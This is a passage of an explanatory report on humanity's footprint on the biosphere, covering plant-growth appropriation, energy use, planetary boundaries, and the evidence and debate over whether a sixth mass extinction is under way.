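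- **About 25%.** In 2013, Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues subtracted what was left for other species, and found that HANPP had risen from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005, or from 6.9 to 14.8 billion tonnes. Wang (2024), in *Demand-side insights for steering human appropriation of net primary productivity*, also reports a doubling over the 20th century.
- **About 30%.** The 2023 update of the planetary boundaries, *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, compares human use with average plant growth before industry, 55.9 billion tonnes a year. Wong Hearing and colleagues give the amount taken as 16.8 billion tonnes, which is 30% of that.

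The switch to a pre-industrial baseline explains part of the rise from 25% to 30%. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has sped up plant growth, so potential plant growth was lower in pre-industrial times. Dividing Krausmann's 14.8 billion tonnes by the lower pre-industrial figure gives 26.5%. The rest of the difference comes from a larger estimate of what people take.

The newest figures are lower because the estimate of prevented growth has shrunk, from about 6 billion tonnes in 2000 (Helmut Haberl and colleagues, 2007) to 1.4 billion in 2020 (Matej and colleagues). Better yields explain some of this change, but a fall this large in 20 years is probably due more to different models and data. The drop from 30% to 19% doesn't show that people have begun to take less, because the harvest rose from about 8 to 10 billion tonnes between the two studies.

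*Agricultural net primary production in relation to that liberated by the extinction* (2010) estimates that when the large plant-eaters of the last ice age died out, plant growth containing about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon a year became available, or 2.5% of all plant growth on land. Farming used less than this amount until about 320 years ago (range 250 to 500 years), and now uses about six times as much.

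In total, early farmers took no more plant growth than the lost animals had eaten, although they didn't always take it in the same places. In 1850, some of the growth those animals would have eaten was still unused in the western United States, South America and Australia. If Manzano and colleagues' higher estimate of animal numbers is right, it may have taken longer for farming to use more plant growth than the animals had.

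### Energy use

The world used about 20 exajoules of energy in 1800, 100 in 1950 and 660 in 2023, according to Our World in Data, which combines Vaclav Smil's historical figures with modern statistics. Historians can reconstruct fossil fuel use since 1800 from production records, but wood, straw and dung mostly left no records, so Smil estimated their use from population and typical consumption.

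Human energy use 10,000 years ago can be estimated only roughly. Four million people each eating 10 million joules of food a day would have used 0.015 exajoules a year, and burning wood might have doubled that. Since 1800, total energy use has grown 33-fold, because there are about eight times as many people and each uses about four times as much energy.

The energy used to get each calorie of food has also grown. According to *Ecological science and tomorrow's world*, hunter-gatherers spent about 0.1 calories of energy for every calorie of food. Farming took about one calorie per calorie of food in 1900 and now takes ten or more. Fossil fuels supply most of the increase.

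People use about a hundredth as much energy as their emissions trap as heat. Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life’s Quest for Energy* puts the trapped heat at more than 4 watts per square metre, or 2 million gigawatts over the whole Earth. World energy use is 660 exajoules a year, or about 21,000 gigawatts. Waste heat from energy use would become important only after energy use had grown a great deal more.

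### Human-made mass and movement

In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020), Emily Elhacham and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute compared the mass of human-made things with the mass of life. They estimated human-made mass from records of the materials that economies consume each year, subtracting what people demolish or throw away. They found that human-made mass in use was about 35 billion tonnes in 1900, or 3% of the mass of life. It reached about 1,150 billion tonnes in 2020 and overtook the mass of life that year, give or take six years.

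This comparison uses dry weight. The carbon in all life corresponds to roughly 1,100 billion tonnes of dry matter. Life weighs about twice as much with water included, and the researchers expected human-made things to outweigh it only in about 2037. The date also depends on past deforestation. If people had not halved the mass of plants, human-made things would still weigh much less than life.

Concrete, sand and gravel make up about four fifths of human-made mass, so the total mainly reflects construction. It is a poor measure of ecological harm, because a tonne of pesticide can do far more damage to wildlife than a tonne of gravel. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* reports that by the early 21st century, people had become the main force reshaping the land surface.

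A second team in the same laboratory, Yuval Rosenberg and colleagues, measured movement by multiplying the total weight of each species by the distance its members travel in a year. The Weizmann Institute of Science reports that human movement is 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. Cars and motorbikes account for 65% of human movement, aircraft for 10% and trains for 5%. Human walking alone is six times the movement of those wild animals.

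Human movement has risen by 4,000% since about 1855, doubling about every 32 years. The total weight of people rose about eightfold over a similar period, so the average person must travel about five times as far as before, now about 30 km a day. The 4,000% figure excludes the sea, where most animal movement takes place. Animal movement there has fallen by about 60% over the same period.

### The Great Acceleration

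Historians and Earth scientists call the surge in human activity after the Second World War the Great Acceleration. In 2004, the chemist Will Steffen and colleagues plotted 24 trends from 1750 onwards. Half were social and economic, such as population and fertiliser use, and half were environmental, such as carbon dioxide and forest loss. Most of the curves steepen sharply around 1950. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026 Figures* (2026) includes a version that extends to 2024.

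Anything that doubles at regular intervals looks almost flat for a long time on an ordinary chart, then seems to shoot up, so a curve of this shape doesn't prove that growth sped up. Doubling times are a better test, and they did get shorter for population and energy use. For energy use, the doubling time fell from 65 years before 1950 to 27 years afterwards.

Cropland did the opposite, largely because farmers began to get much more from each field, and industrial fertiliser was one of the main reasons they could. By 2007, factories accounted for 55% of all nitrogen converted from the air into forms plants can use, according to *Ecological science and tomorrow's world*.

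The growth was also very uneven between countries. Wong Hearing and colleagues attribute most of the environmental change since 1950 to high-consuming societies rather than to humanity as a whole.

### Planetary boundaries

In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries. These are limits on human change to the Earth, meant to keep conditions close to those of the Holocene, the relatively stable period of the past 11,700 years. Each boundary has at least one measurable indicator, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. A zone of increasing risk begins at the boundary, and a high-risk zone follows it.

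PIK publishes an annual assessment called the Planetary Health Check. The 2026 edition finds that seven of the nine boundaries have been crossed. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026) gives the following readings:

| Boundary | 2026 reading | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 426 parts per million of carbon dioxide | High risk |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinction rate of 100 E/MSY; HANPP of 21% | High risk |
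| Nutrient flows | 165 million tonnes of nitrogen and 18.2 million tonnes of phosphorus a year | High risk |
| Novel entities (plastics and other synthetic substances) | No single measure | High risk |
| Land system change | 64% of original forest left | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | Unusual river flows on 22.6% of land; unusual soil moisture on 22% | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | 2.85 on a scale of how easily animals can build shells | Increasing risk |
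| Aerosols (fine particles in the air) | 0.06 difference in haziness between hemispheres | Safe |
| Ozone layer | 286 Dobson units | Safe |

According to PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), humans are further past all seven of the crossed planetary boundaries than ever before, and only ozone and aerosols have improved over the past decade. But Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) reports that aerosols are past the safe level in South Asia and that the recovery of the ozone layer has slowed.

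The number of planetary boundaries crossed rose from three in 2009 to four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025. These counts make change look faster than it was, because researchers added and redefined indicators between assessments. For example, human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) became an indicator in 2023, but according to Wong Hearing and colleagues, it had passed its 10% limit in the late 19th century.

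In 2012, Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, argued that most of the framework's boundaries have no known global tipping point, so the limits are arbitrary. Supporters reply that the boundaries mark rising risk rather than tipping points. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 update, compares crossing a boundary to having high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but not certain. *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026) quotes this comparison, although its headline suggests something much closer to a tipping point.

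The reply answers the criticism that the boundaries are false tipping points, but it doesn't show that the limits are in the right places. Doctors set blood pressure limits by following many patients, but there is only one Earth to study. Stenzel and colleagues say that a planet-wide threshold for their two indicators has yet to be found.

The Holocene baseline is also disputed. Its supporters argue, as *Reflections on the past and future of whole Earth system science* does, that the Holocene is the only state of the Earth known to be able to support the modern world. That is a good reason for caution, but most of the modern world developed while conditions were moving away from the baseline. The human population has grown more than fivefold since HANPP passed the 10% boundary, though the damage from crossing it could come later.

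José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm (2018) object to the biodiversity limits in particular. They argue that a global extinction rate reveals little about how well any ecosystem works, and that a "safe" limit could encourage governments to allow damage up to that point. Rockström and colleagues replied that the critics had misread the framework, which does not permit such damage. Stenzel's local maps partly address the complaint about global averages, but they measure changes in vegetation, water and nutrients, not numbers of species.

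The value of the HANPP indicator can depend heavily on method. Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) puts it at 30%, well above the high-risk line of 20%. A year later it was 21%, just above the line. Dividing Matej and colleagues' figure of 11.7 billion tonnes by the Holocene figure of 55.9 billion also gives 21%, so the new data probably explain the drop.

People have crossed the 10% limit only if the extra plant growth caused by carbon dioxide is reserved for nature. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* explains that the limit reserves all of this extra growth, plus 90% of Holocene plant growth. By Matej and colleagues' figures, about 50.6 billion tonnes a year remain for other species, which is already 90% of the Holocene total. Reserving the extra growth makes sense because it absorbs some of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but doing so makes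 the indicator partly a measure of climate protection.

### What is still rising

Energy use and human-made mass are still rising fast, and neither is close to a physical limit. But energy use has grown by only 1–2% a year over the past decade, below its average rate since 1950. Carbon dioxide will keep building up in the atmosphere as long as emissions exceed what plants, soils and oceans absorb.

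The human population is still growing, but ever more slowly. The total area of farmland has fallen slightly since about 2000, because pasture has shrunk by more than cropland has grown. But people are still clearing land in the tropics, and new fields there can destroy far more species than return to abandoned pasture elsewhere.

Land area is fixed, and HANPP cannot exceed 100% of potential plant growth. It has already reached 68% on cropland, but only 15% on grazing land and 11% in managed forests. HANPP therefore has the most room to rise outside cropland, and large plantations of energy crops could take up much of that room.

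*Functional saturation of Earth's habitable domains* argues that people have already exceeded the land's capacity to support stable societies. This argument relies heavily on the planetary boundaries, so it shares their uncertainties. Asia's harvests also show that food production can keep rising on a fixed area of land.

Earlier warnings about limits met a similar objection. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, predicted that the economy would collapse as resources ran out. According to *Ecological limits*, sceptics replied that there were more resources than the report assumed and that people would use them more efficiently. When the researchers doubled the resources in their computer model, the economy still collapsed, this time because of pollution. That result depended on the model's assumptions about pollution, but it shows why a larger supply of materials wouldn't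 by itself remove the danger to the biosphere.

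## How many species have humans driven extinct, and is the rate rising?

The Red List, the main international register of threatened species, records about 900 extinctions since 1500. The true number is higher, possibly more than a hundred times higher, because biologists have assessed fewer than one in ten known species. The rate of recorded extinctions in several groups peaked about a century ago, but many living species may have too little habitat left to survive. People also wiped out many large animals thousands of years before anyone kept records.

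### The large animals of the last ice age

Barnosky's count of 178 large mammal species covers the period from about 50,000 to 3,000 years ago. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* covers the past 126,000 years and includes small mammals. It reports at least 351 extinct species, 80 of them lost since 1500.

The biggest animals were the most likely to die out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to the year 1000, including three species of elephant and four of rhinoceros. Those lost included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Very few mammals weighing 1–9 kg died out.

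Researchers have argued about the cause for more than 200 years. Two explanations remain credible: people, mainly through hunting, and changes in climate.

Large animals disappeared at very different times in different places, usually after people arrived, which is strong evidence that people helped cause the extinctions. The arrival dates below come from Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, and the extinction dates from Svenning and colleagues.

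| Place | People arrived (years ago) | Large animals disappeared (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | at least 65,000 | 60,000–40,000 |
| The Americas | 20,000–15,000 | from 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 |
| New Caledonia | 4,000–3,000 | about 3,000 |
| New Zealand | under 1,000 | about 600 |

Large animals survived longer on islands that people reached late. Ground sloths lived in the Antilles until about 4,000 years ago, long after most of their mainland relatives had died out. Steller's sea cow once lived across the North Pacific. By the 18th century it survived only around uninhabited islands off Kamchatka, where hunters wiped it out within about 30 years of finding it.

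Hunting also explains why a species' size had so much effect on whether it died out. Large mammals breed slowly, so they can't replace heavy losses. If hunting shrinks a population by only 1% a year, the population falls by 99.9% in about 700 years. A few hunters could therefore wipe out a species without killing large numbers at once.

The evidence that climate caused extinctions is strongest in the far north. Models show that the area with a climate suitable for woolly mammoths shrank greatly as the ice age ended. Some mammoths certainly died out without human involvement. Russell Graham and colleagues reported in 2016 that the mammoths of St Paul Island, off Alaska, vanished about 5,600 years ago, thousands of years before any known human visit, probably because their fresh water ran out.

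Climate is much less convincing as a global explanation. Mammoths, mastodons and their relatives had lived in North America for 16 million years and in Europe for 18 million, through many ice ages at least as severe as the last. Most of the 134 extinct land mammals weighing over 100 kg lived in temperate or tropical places, where the end of the ice age should have done less harm. Earlier climate changes caused extinctions among trees and molluscs, but did not hit large mammals especially hard.

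Fungal spores in lake mud give a more precise test. Some fungi grow on dung, so the number of their spores in each layer shows roughly how many large plant-eaters lived nearby. In eastern North America, the spores declined 14,000–13,000 years ago, before the sudden cooling that researchers once blamed for the extinctions. At an Australian site, they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was stable. The evidence from Brazil and Peru is less clear because some declines there coincided with wetter weather.

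The hunting explanation has gaps too. Archaeologists have found many places where people killed large animals in the Americas and Eurasia, but none in Australia or New Guinea. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* used 659 dated fossils and found no link with aridity or climate swings, but also estimated that the animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. South American kill sites span about 10,000 years. These long overlaps rule out the old theory that hunters wiped out a continent's large animals within centuries, and fit slow decline under growing human populations much better.

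Most specialists now accept that people played at least some part in the late Quaternary extinctions of large animals. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) mapped the losses country by country. They found that losses were worst where no earlier human relatives had lived before people arrived, and milder in Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans. Jens-Christian Svenning worked on both this study and the 2024 review, but the review cites several analyses by other groups that also find a dominant human role.

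Researchers disagree about how much climate contributed to these extinctions. Svenning and colleagues think it contributed almost nothing, while Cowie and colleagues describe a consensus that both climate and people mattered, and that people usually mattered more. The evidence supports people as the main cause worldwide, though shrinking habitat probably made it easier for hunters to wipe out Arctic species.

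### Recorded extinctions since 1500

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, which mainly ranks species by their risk of extinction and lists extinct species as a by-product. As of its July 2026 update, the list covered 175,909 species, nearly 50,000 of them threatened, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026). The update also confirmed the extinction of five marsupials.

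The list covers only extinctions since 1500, so it leaves out some of the worst losses of birds. About half of Hawaii's bird species died out in the 500 years before Europeans arrived in 1778, after Polynesian settlers cleared land and brought predators. The palaeontologist David Steadman estimated in 1995 that people had wiped out as many as 2,000 bird species across the tropical Pacific, though this may be too high.

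Assessors declare a species extinct only when exhaustive searches of all its likely habitat, at the right seasons and times of day, have left no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died. They are cautious because governments usually stop protecting a species once it is officially extinct. Biologists call a premature declaration the "Romeo error", after Shakespeare's Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly thinks Juliet is dead.

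This caution keeps some almost certainly extinct species off the list of extinct species. The last reliable sighting of the Eskimo curlew, a North American wading bird, was in 1963, but Cowie and colleagues found it still listed as critically endangered. The Red List marks such species as "possibly extinct". In 2020, 986 species had that label or the equivalent for species that may survive only in captivity, compared with 882 listed as extinct.

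The count is fairly good for mammals and birds. By 2020, 249 of the 16,124 species with enough data had died out since 1500, or 1.5%. For invertebrates, which make up at least 95% of known animal species, it is very poor:

- Assessors had evaluated only 1.6% of the roughly 1.5 million known invertebrates, and had too little data to judge 27% of those.
- For insects, they had evaluated 9,793 species out of about 1.05 million and listed 63 as extinct. About 61% of the insects they evaluated were dragonflies, damselflies, butterflies or moths.
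- In one random sample of beetles, 53% of species were known from a single place and 13% from a single specimen. Nobody can search such a beetle's whole range, because nobody knows what its range is.

Many species must also have died out before anyone described them. By one estimate, undescribed species account for up to 59% of vertebrate extinctions, depending on the group and region. The biologist E. O. Wilson called such losses "Centinelan extinctions" after Centinela, a ridge in Ecuador where farmers cleared a forest full of plants that botanists knew from nowhere else. But in 2024 Dawson White and colleagues reported that nearly all of Centinela's supposedly lost plants grow in other places. A species recorded only once may be extinct or may live where few botanists go.

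### The case for a sixth mass extinction

In 2015, Gerardo Ceballos of the National Autonomous University of Mexico and colleagues made the best-known case that vertebrates are going extinct faster than the background rate. They used a high background rate, 2 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), so that any excess would be hard to dismiss. At that rate, about 9 of the vertebrate species they considered should have died out between 1900 and 2014. They found 477 that were extinct, extinct in the wild or possibly extinct, about 53 times as many. Counting only those classed as extinct, they found 198.

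In 2023 Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich of Stanford University did a similar calculation for genera. The loss of a genus can remove a whole branch of the evolutionary tree. They examined about 5,400 genera of land vertebrates and found that 73 had disappeared since 1500. They estimated that this was 35 times the background rate, at which the same losses would have taken about 18,000 years. They concluded that the extinction of genera was accelerating and threatened civilisation.

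Both studies show that vertebrate species are going extinct much faster than usual, but not that the same is true of insects or plants, which make up most known species.

Cowie and colleagues tried to fill this gap with molluscs, the second-largest group of animals. Snails are useful because their shells can remain on the ground for years after the last living animal has died. The estimate builds on work by Claire Régnier and colleagues, who in 2015 took a random sample of 200 land snail species, which avoids the Red List's bias towards well-known species. They asked specialists which of the 200 were probably extinct, and made a separate estimate from the dates when collectors had last found each species.

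Cowie and colleagues extrapolate from such mollusc data to estimate that 7.5–13% of all known species have gone extinct since about 1500. That is 150,000 to 260,000 of the 2 million known species, or 170 to 295 times the number of extinctions on the Red List at the time of their estimate. They describe the extrapolation as bold.

An estimate based on molluscs is probably too high for life as a whole, because molluscs have suffered unusually heavy losses. According to Cowie, about 300 of the roughly 6,000 assessed mollusc species, or 5%, are extinct. The figure for insects is 0.9%. The ratio is similar for genera. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* reports that 0.77% of mollusc genera and 0.16% of insect genera are extinct.

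If unrecorded losses follow the same ratio, perhaps 1.5–2.5% of insects have died out. This estimate could still be too low, since dragonflies and butterflies can fly to new habitat more easily than many other insects. Even 1.5% would be about 16,000 species, 250 times the number on the 2020 list.

### The challenge from Wiens and Saban

John Wiens of the University of Arizona and Kristen Saban, now at Harvard, argued in several 2025 papers that the evidence does not support a sixth mass extinction, though they accept that there is a serious extinction crisis.

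Their study of genera covered all plants and animals on the Red List, while Ceballos and Ehrlich had covered only land vertebrates. They found that 102 of the 22,760 genera with at least one assessed species were extinct, or 0.45%. Birds and mammals accounted for 58 of them. About three quarters of the extinct genera had lived only on islands, and about 80% had contained only a single species. Ten whole families and two orders of birds, all confined to islands, also went extinct. New Zealand's moas were one of those orders.

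A second study covered 912 species that died out over the past 500 years. Stolte (2025) reports in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* that extinction rates for plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about 100 years ago. According to Mongabay, nearly two thirds of the 912 species lived on islands, and almost a quarter of the island losses were in Hawaii. On the continents, three quarters of the extinctions were in rivers and lakes.

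Animals that people brought with them, such as rats, pigs and goats, caused most island extinctions. Most threatened species today live on continents and are losing their habitat. Saban and Wiens found that a group's past losses were a poor guide to how threatened it is now, so they object to projecting past rates into the future. This objection also applies to optimistic projections, since the slowdown in past extinctions would be an equally poor guide to extinctions in mainland forests.

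Accounts of the study differ on climate change. Stolte reports no evidence that climate change had caused more extinctions over the past 200 years. Mongabay reports both that there was no clear sign of this and that extinctions from climate change had increased significantly. The recorded number of extinctions from climate change is small in either case.

### Has the rate really fallen?

The same record can show extinctions speeding up when counted by century and slowing down when counted by decade. In the genus data, losses rose from century to century, and the 20th century had the most. But the decades with the most losses were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and the rate fell after that. The decade counts are the better guide to whether the rate is rising now.

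They are also most likely to miss recent extinctions, because assessors wait for years of failed searches before declaring one. Wiens and Saban checked the effect of this delay by adding 37 "possibly extinct" genera to the 102. The three peak decades stayed the same, but some decades between the 1960s and 2000s also had fairly high rates. Among the possibly extinct genera alone, extinctions peaked in the 1960s. The delay therefore makes the slowdown look larger than it was, but probably doesn't explain all of it.

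That check works best for mammals and birds, which people look for. A beetle that vanished from a cleared forest in 2010 would probably not be listed as possibly extinct, because nobody would have assessed it. The apparent decline in arthropod extinctions is therefore much weaker evidence than the decline in bird extinctions.

There are good reasons to expect a real slowdown in extinctions in some places. Many of the most vulnerable island species, such as flightless birds preyed on by rats, were already extinct by 1900, which left fewer to lose. Conservation has also helped. According to Mongabay, a 2024 review by Penny Langhammer and colleagues examined 665 conservation trials and found that two thirds had improved biodiversity or slowed its decline. Removing invasive species from islands worked especially well. Euronews' *‘Conservation works’* (2026) reports recoveries of the sei whale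 and the Arabian oryx, an antelope that hunters had wiped out in the wild.

For birds and mammals, then, the rate of outright extinction has probably fallen since the early 20th century. For most other species, nobody knows.

### The exchange with Cowie and others

Wiens and Saban began the exchange in February 2025 with an opinion article in *Trends in Ecology and Evolution*. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine replied in the same journal that Wiens and Saban had made the losses look small by dividing known extinctions by the number of all known species. Most of those species have never been assessed, so some may have gone extinct unnoticed. Cowie and colleagues wanted to divide by the number of assessed species instead.

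The choice makes an enormous difference. The table works out the rates over 500 years.

| What is counted | Extinct since 1500 | Out of | Share | Rate (E/MSY) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded extinctions among all known species | 912 | about 2 million | 0.05% | 0.9 |
| Recorded extinctions among assessed species | 912 | about 163,000 | 0.6% | 11 |
| Mammals and birds | 249 | 16,124 | 1.5% | 31 |
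| Cowie and colleagues' estimate from molluscs | 150,000–260,000 | about 2 million | 7.5–13% | 150–260 |

The modern rate looks much like an ordinary background rate on the first line, but is hundreds of times higher on the last. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* quotes 150–260 E/MSY as the rate for the past 500 years, but does not mention that extrapolating from molluscs gives the same range.

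Cowie and colleagues are right about the first line, which gives only a minimum because it treats every unassessed species as alive. Dividing by assessed species is better but still biased. Assessors choose some species because they seem threatened, which raises the estimate, and neglect others that live in tiny areas, which lowers it. Nobody has measured which bias is larger. The genus study already used assessed genera as its main denominator, so Cowie and colleagues' criticism does not affect its 0.45%.

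The Spectator (2025) quotes Cowie as writing that playing down a mass extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen". That may be a reason to choose words carefully, but it isn't evidence about how many species have died out. Wiens and Saban (2025) replied in August under the title *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*. The title overstates what their critics had conceded. In 2022, Cowie and colleagues agreed that Earth had not yet lost 75% of its species, but they thought that a mass extinction had "probably started".

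Ceballos and Ehrlich object to the genus study in Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*. Ceballos calls it a matter of semantics, and Ehrlich argues that counting extinct species misses the point if most insects disappear but a small population of each species survives. In an email to CNN, quoted in Hunt (2025), *New research, at odds with 2023 study*, they defended their position, writing that species and genera are disappearing faster than at any other time in the last million years.

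Neither view had prevailed by the end of 2026. In January, Lyon, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Life on New Earth*, still described "much debate and uncertainty" over whether present losses will amount to a mass extinction. In December, Anthropology.net's *Humans rank 2nd of 31 episodes for speed of biosphere loss* (2026) covered a new Royal Society paper that puts the current rate above 100 E/MSY, close to the rate Cowie and colleagues infer and far above the rate of recorded extinctions.

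Some of these disagreements are about data. More surveys of randomly chosen invertebrates could show how many extinctions the Red List misses, whether molluscs are typical, and whether the extinction rate has fallen outside the well-studied groups.

Other disagreements are about the meaning of "mass extinction", which no survey could settle. Cowie and colleagues apply the term to a process that may eventually eliminate 75% of species, while Wiens and Saban want evidence that losses are heading toward that level. Ceballos and Ehrlich give great weight to shrinking populations, which the usual definition doesn't count. *A Sixth Mass Extinction?* (2024) attributes part of the dispute to such vague language. Stuart Butchart of the conservation charity BirdLife International told CNN that past mass extinctions took tens of thousands to millions of years, so it is very hard to tell from a few centuries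 whether another has begun.

The two sides disagree less about the danger than about whether to call it a mass extinction. Wiens told Science News that climate change could still wipe out 30–40% of all species in the next 100 years, but he would not call that a mass extinction, which would require about twice that loss.

### Extinction debt and the million threatened species

A forest can lose most of its area in a decade, but its species may take much longer to die out. A tree can stand for centuries in a patch where its seedlings no longer survive, and a few dozen birds can keep breeding for generations before a bad year kills the last of them. In 1994 David Tilman and colleagues named these delayed losses the extinction debt.

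Thomas Brooks, Stuart Pimm and Joseph Oyugi studied birds in fragments of Kenyan forest and estimated in 1999 that a fragment takes about 50 years to lose half of the species it will eventually lose. If that rate holds, three quarters of those species are gone after 100 years and seven eighths after 150. Recorded extinctions can therefore stay low for decades after the damage that will cause them.

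Ecologists usually estimate the eventual loss from the species–area relationship. Larger areas contain more species, but the number rises more slowly than the area:

S = cA^z

In the species-area equation, S = cA^z, S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants that researchers fit to data. The value of z is often about 0.25. With that value, if clearing halves a habitat, 84% of its species (0.5^0.25) should survive and 16% should eventually die out. If clearing removes 90% of the habitat, 44% should die out. These results depend heavily on z, and with z at 0.15, the same 90% loss should cause only 29% to die out.

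The forests of eastern North America provide a check on the method. Settlers cleared about half of them, though not all at once, and four of the region's roughly 160 species of forest birds died out. Pimm and Robert Askins pointed out in 1995 that only 28 of the species lived nowhere else, and a 16% loss among those 28 would be between four and five species. Critics had applied the 16% to all 160 species, which gives about 25 extinctions, and took the difference as proof that the method exaggerates.

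The method can thus work well for species that live nowhere else. However, Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell showed in 2011 that it tends to overestimate losses, because finding the first member of a species usually takes less area than removing the last one. It can also underestimate them, because it ignores hunting, disease and climate change and assumes that the remaining habitat is as good as before. Cowie and colleagues note that researchers have criticised such estimates both as too high and as too low, but that all of them imply substantial losses.

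Much of the public alarm comes from a related figure, the million species that face extinction according to a 2019 report by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. The report did not list a million species. Its researchers started from an estimated 8.1 million animal and plant species, most of them undescribed, and multiplied by the share they thought was threatened:

- About 5.5 million are insects. They tentatively assumed that 10% are threatened, which gives 550,000.
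- The other 2.6 million include the better-known groups, where about 25% of assessed species are threatened. That gives 650,000.

The total is 1.2 million, which the report rounds to "around 1 million". The insect share is the weakest part of the estimate. In 2023 Axel Hochkirch and colleagues found that 24% of assessed European invertebrates were threatened. Applying that share to all insects would raise the total to about 2 million. But Europe may not be typical, and its insects are much better known than those of the tropics.

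Threatened species may also survive. The label "threatened" covers the Red List categories vulnerable, endangered and critically endangered. A species can qualify for the lowest category, vulnerable, if it has a 10% chance of extinction within 100 years, although assessors mostly rely on signs such as a shrinking population or range. The IPBES figure closest to an extinction debt is smaller, at more than 500,000 land species, or about 9% of the total. The report estimated that these species have too little habitat left to survive in the long term unless people restore some of it.

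The share of threatened species varies greatly between groups. Lyon and colleagues give 41% for amphibians, 37% for sharks and 71% for cycads, which are palm-like plants. If even a fifth of these threatened species died out over the next few centuries, the losses would far exceed all extinctions recorded since 1500. The slowdown in recorded extinctions could then be a lull between past losses on islands and future losses on mainlands.

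### The Living Planet Index

Populations can shrink a great deal without any species dying out. The best-known measure of population change, the Living Planet Index, shows an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022 across 35,803 populations of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish (WWF, *Living Planet Report 2026*).

The index averages the rates of change in different populations, however many animals each one contains. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains why this doesn't mean that the world has lost 73% of its wild animals or 73% of its species, as people often think. Only 50% of the populations declined, while 43% grew and 7% were stable.

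Suppose, for example, that one population falls from 100 animals to 10 while another rises from 100 to 200. The first is now 0.1 times its old size and the second is 2 times its old size. The index uses the geometric mean, which here is the square root of 0.1 × 2, or about 0.45, so it shows an average decline of 55%. Yet half of the populations grew, and the total number of animals rose from 200 to 210.

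The real index also gives some populations more weight than others, to make up for uneven coverage. Few of its records go back to 1970, and many are short or patchy. The headline figure rose from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in 2024, and was still 73% in 2026. For the 2024 edition, the researchers had added new populations and removed non-native species, which shifted the whole curve, so the rise doesn't show a sudden fall in wildlife.

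A few extreme cases can strongly affect an average of this kind. In 2020 Brian Leung and colleagues reanalysed an earlier version of the data. When they left out the fastest-declining populations, fewer than 3% of the total, the overall decline disappeared. This shows that severe losses are concentrated in certain places and groups, and that the average describes a typical population badly. It doesn't show that wildlife is doing well, because the collapses in those populations were real.

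The index supports part of Ehrlich's argument, since it shows that many populations have shrunk severely even though few vertebrate species have died out. It can't support his claim about insects, because it doesn't include them. It also can't show whether extinctions are speeding up, because a population that falls from a million to 100,000 affects the index as much as one that falls from 100 to 10, though only the second is close to disappearing.

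### Species gains

Chris Thomas, an ecologist at the University of York, argues in The Conversation that counting only losses is misleading, because people have also moved species around the world and created conditions in which new ones evolve. Nearly 2,000 additional species have established themselves in Britain over the past couple of thousand years, far more than have died out there.

Some new species come from hybrids, such as the Italian sparrow, which descends from house sparrows that bred with Spanish sparrows. Others form when a population takes up a new habitat. After European settlers brought apple trees to North America, a native fly began to live on apples and became distinct from its ancestors. Thomas thinks new species may now be forming faster than ever before. In 2013 he wrote that Europe had gained more new plant species over the previous three centuries than it was known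 to have lost.

Local surveys partly support him. Lyon and colleagues, who include Thomas, report that the number of plant species has stayed the same or risen in most of the regions and countries monitored over the past 50 to 100 years. At individual sites, the average number of species has barely changed, although species have been replaced faster. A 2025 study by François Keck and colleagues found about 20% fewer species at sites that people had affected than at less disturbed ones. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the monitoring data follow the same sites over time, and many of those sites had already lost species before monitoring began.

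The number of species can also rise locally while falling globally. Suppose ten islands each have ten species that live nowhere else. Every island then loses two of them and gains the same five weeds from the mainland. Each island now has 13 species, but the world has lost 20 and gained none. Most of Britain's 2,000 newcomers are like these weeds in that they already existed elsewhere.

Only newly evolved species can offset extinctions worldwide, and Cowie and colleagues reply that evolution cannot keep up with present losses. Gao, Liu and colleagues take the same view of plants, the group in which hybrids form new species most readily, in *Plant extinction excels plant speciation in the Anthropocene* (2020). Europe favours Thomas's argument because the ice ages had already left much of it with few plants that grow nowhere else. New hybrid species can also die out quickly. The York groundsel,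 a weed that botanists discovered in York in 1979, had vanished from the wild by about 2000, and conservationists reintroduced it from stored seed in 2023.

A simple count of species also gives a new sparrow the same weight as a lost order of birds. The Italian sparrow differs only slightly from its two parent species, while the moas had been evolving separately for tens of millions of years.

Thomas accepts that species are dying out very fast and that this could become a sixth mass extinction. He expects diversity to recover and perhaps exceed its old level, as it did after the earlier five, but he thinks this will take about a million years.

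## How does the present compare with past mass extinctions?

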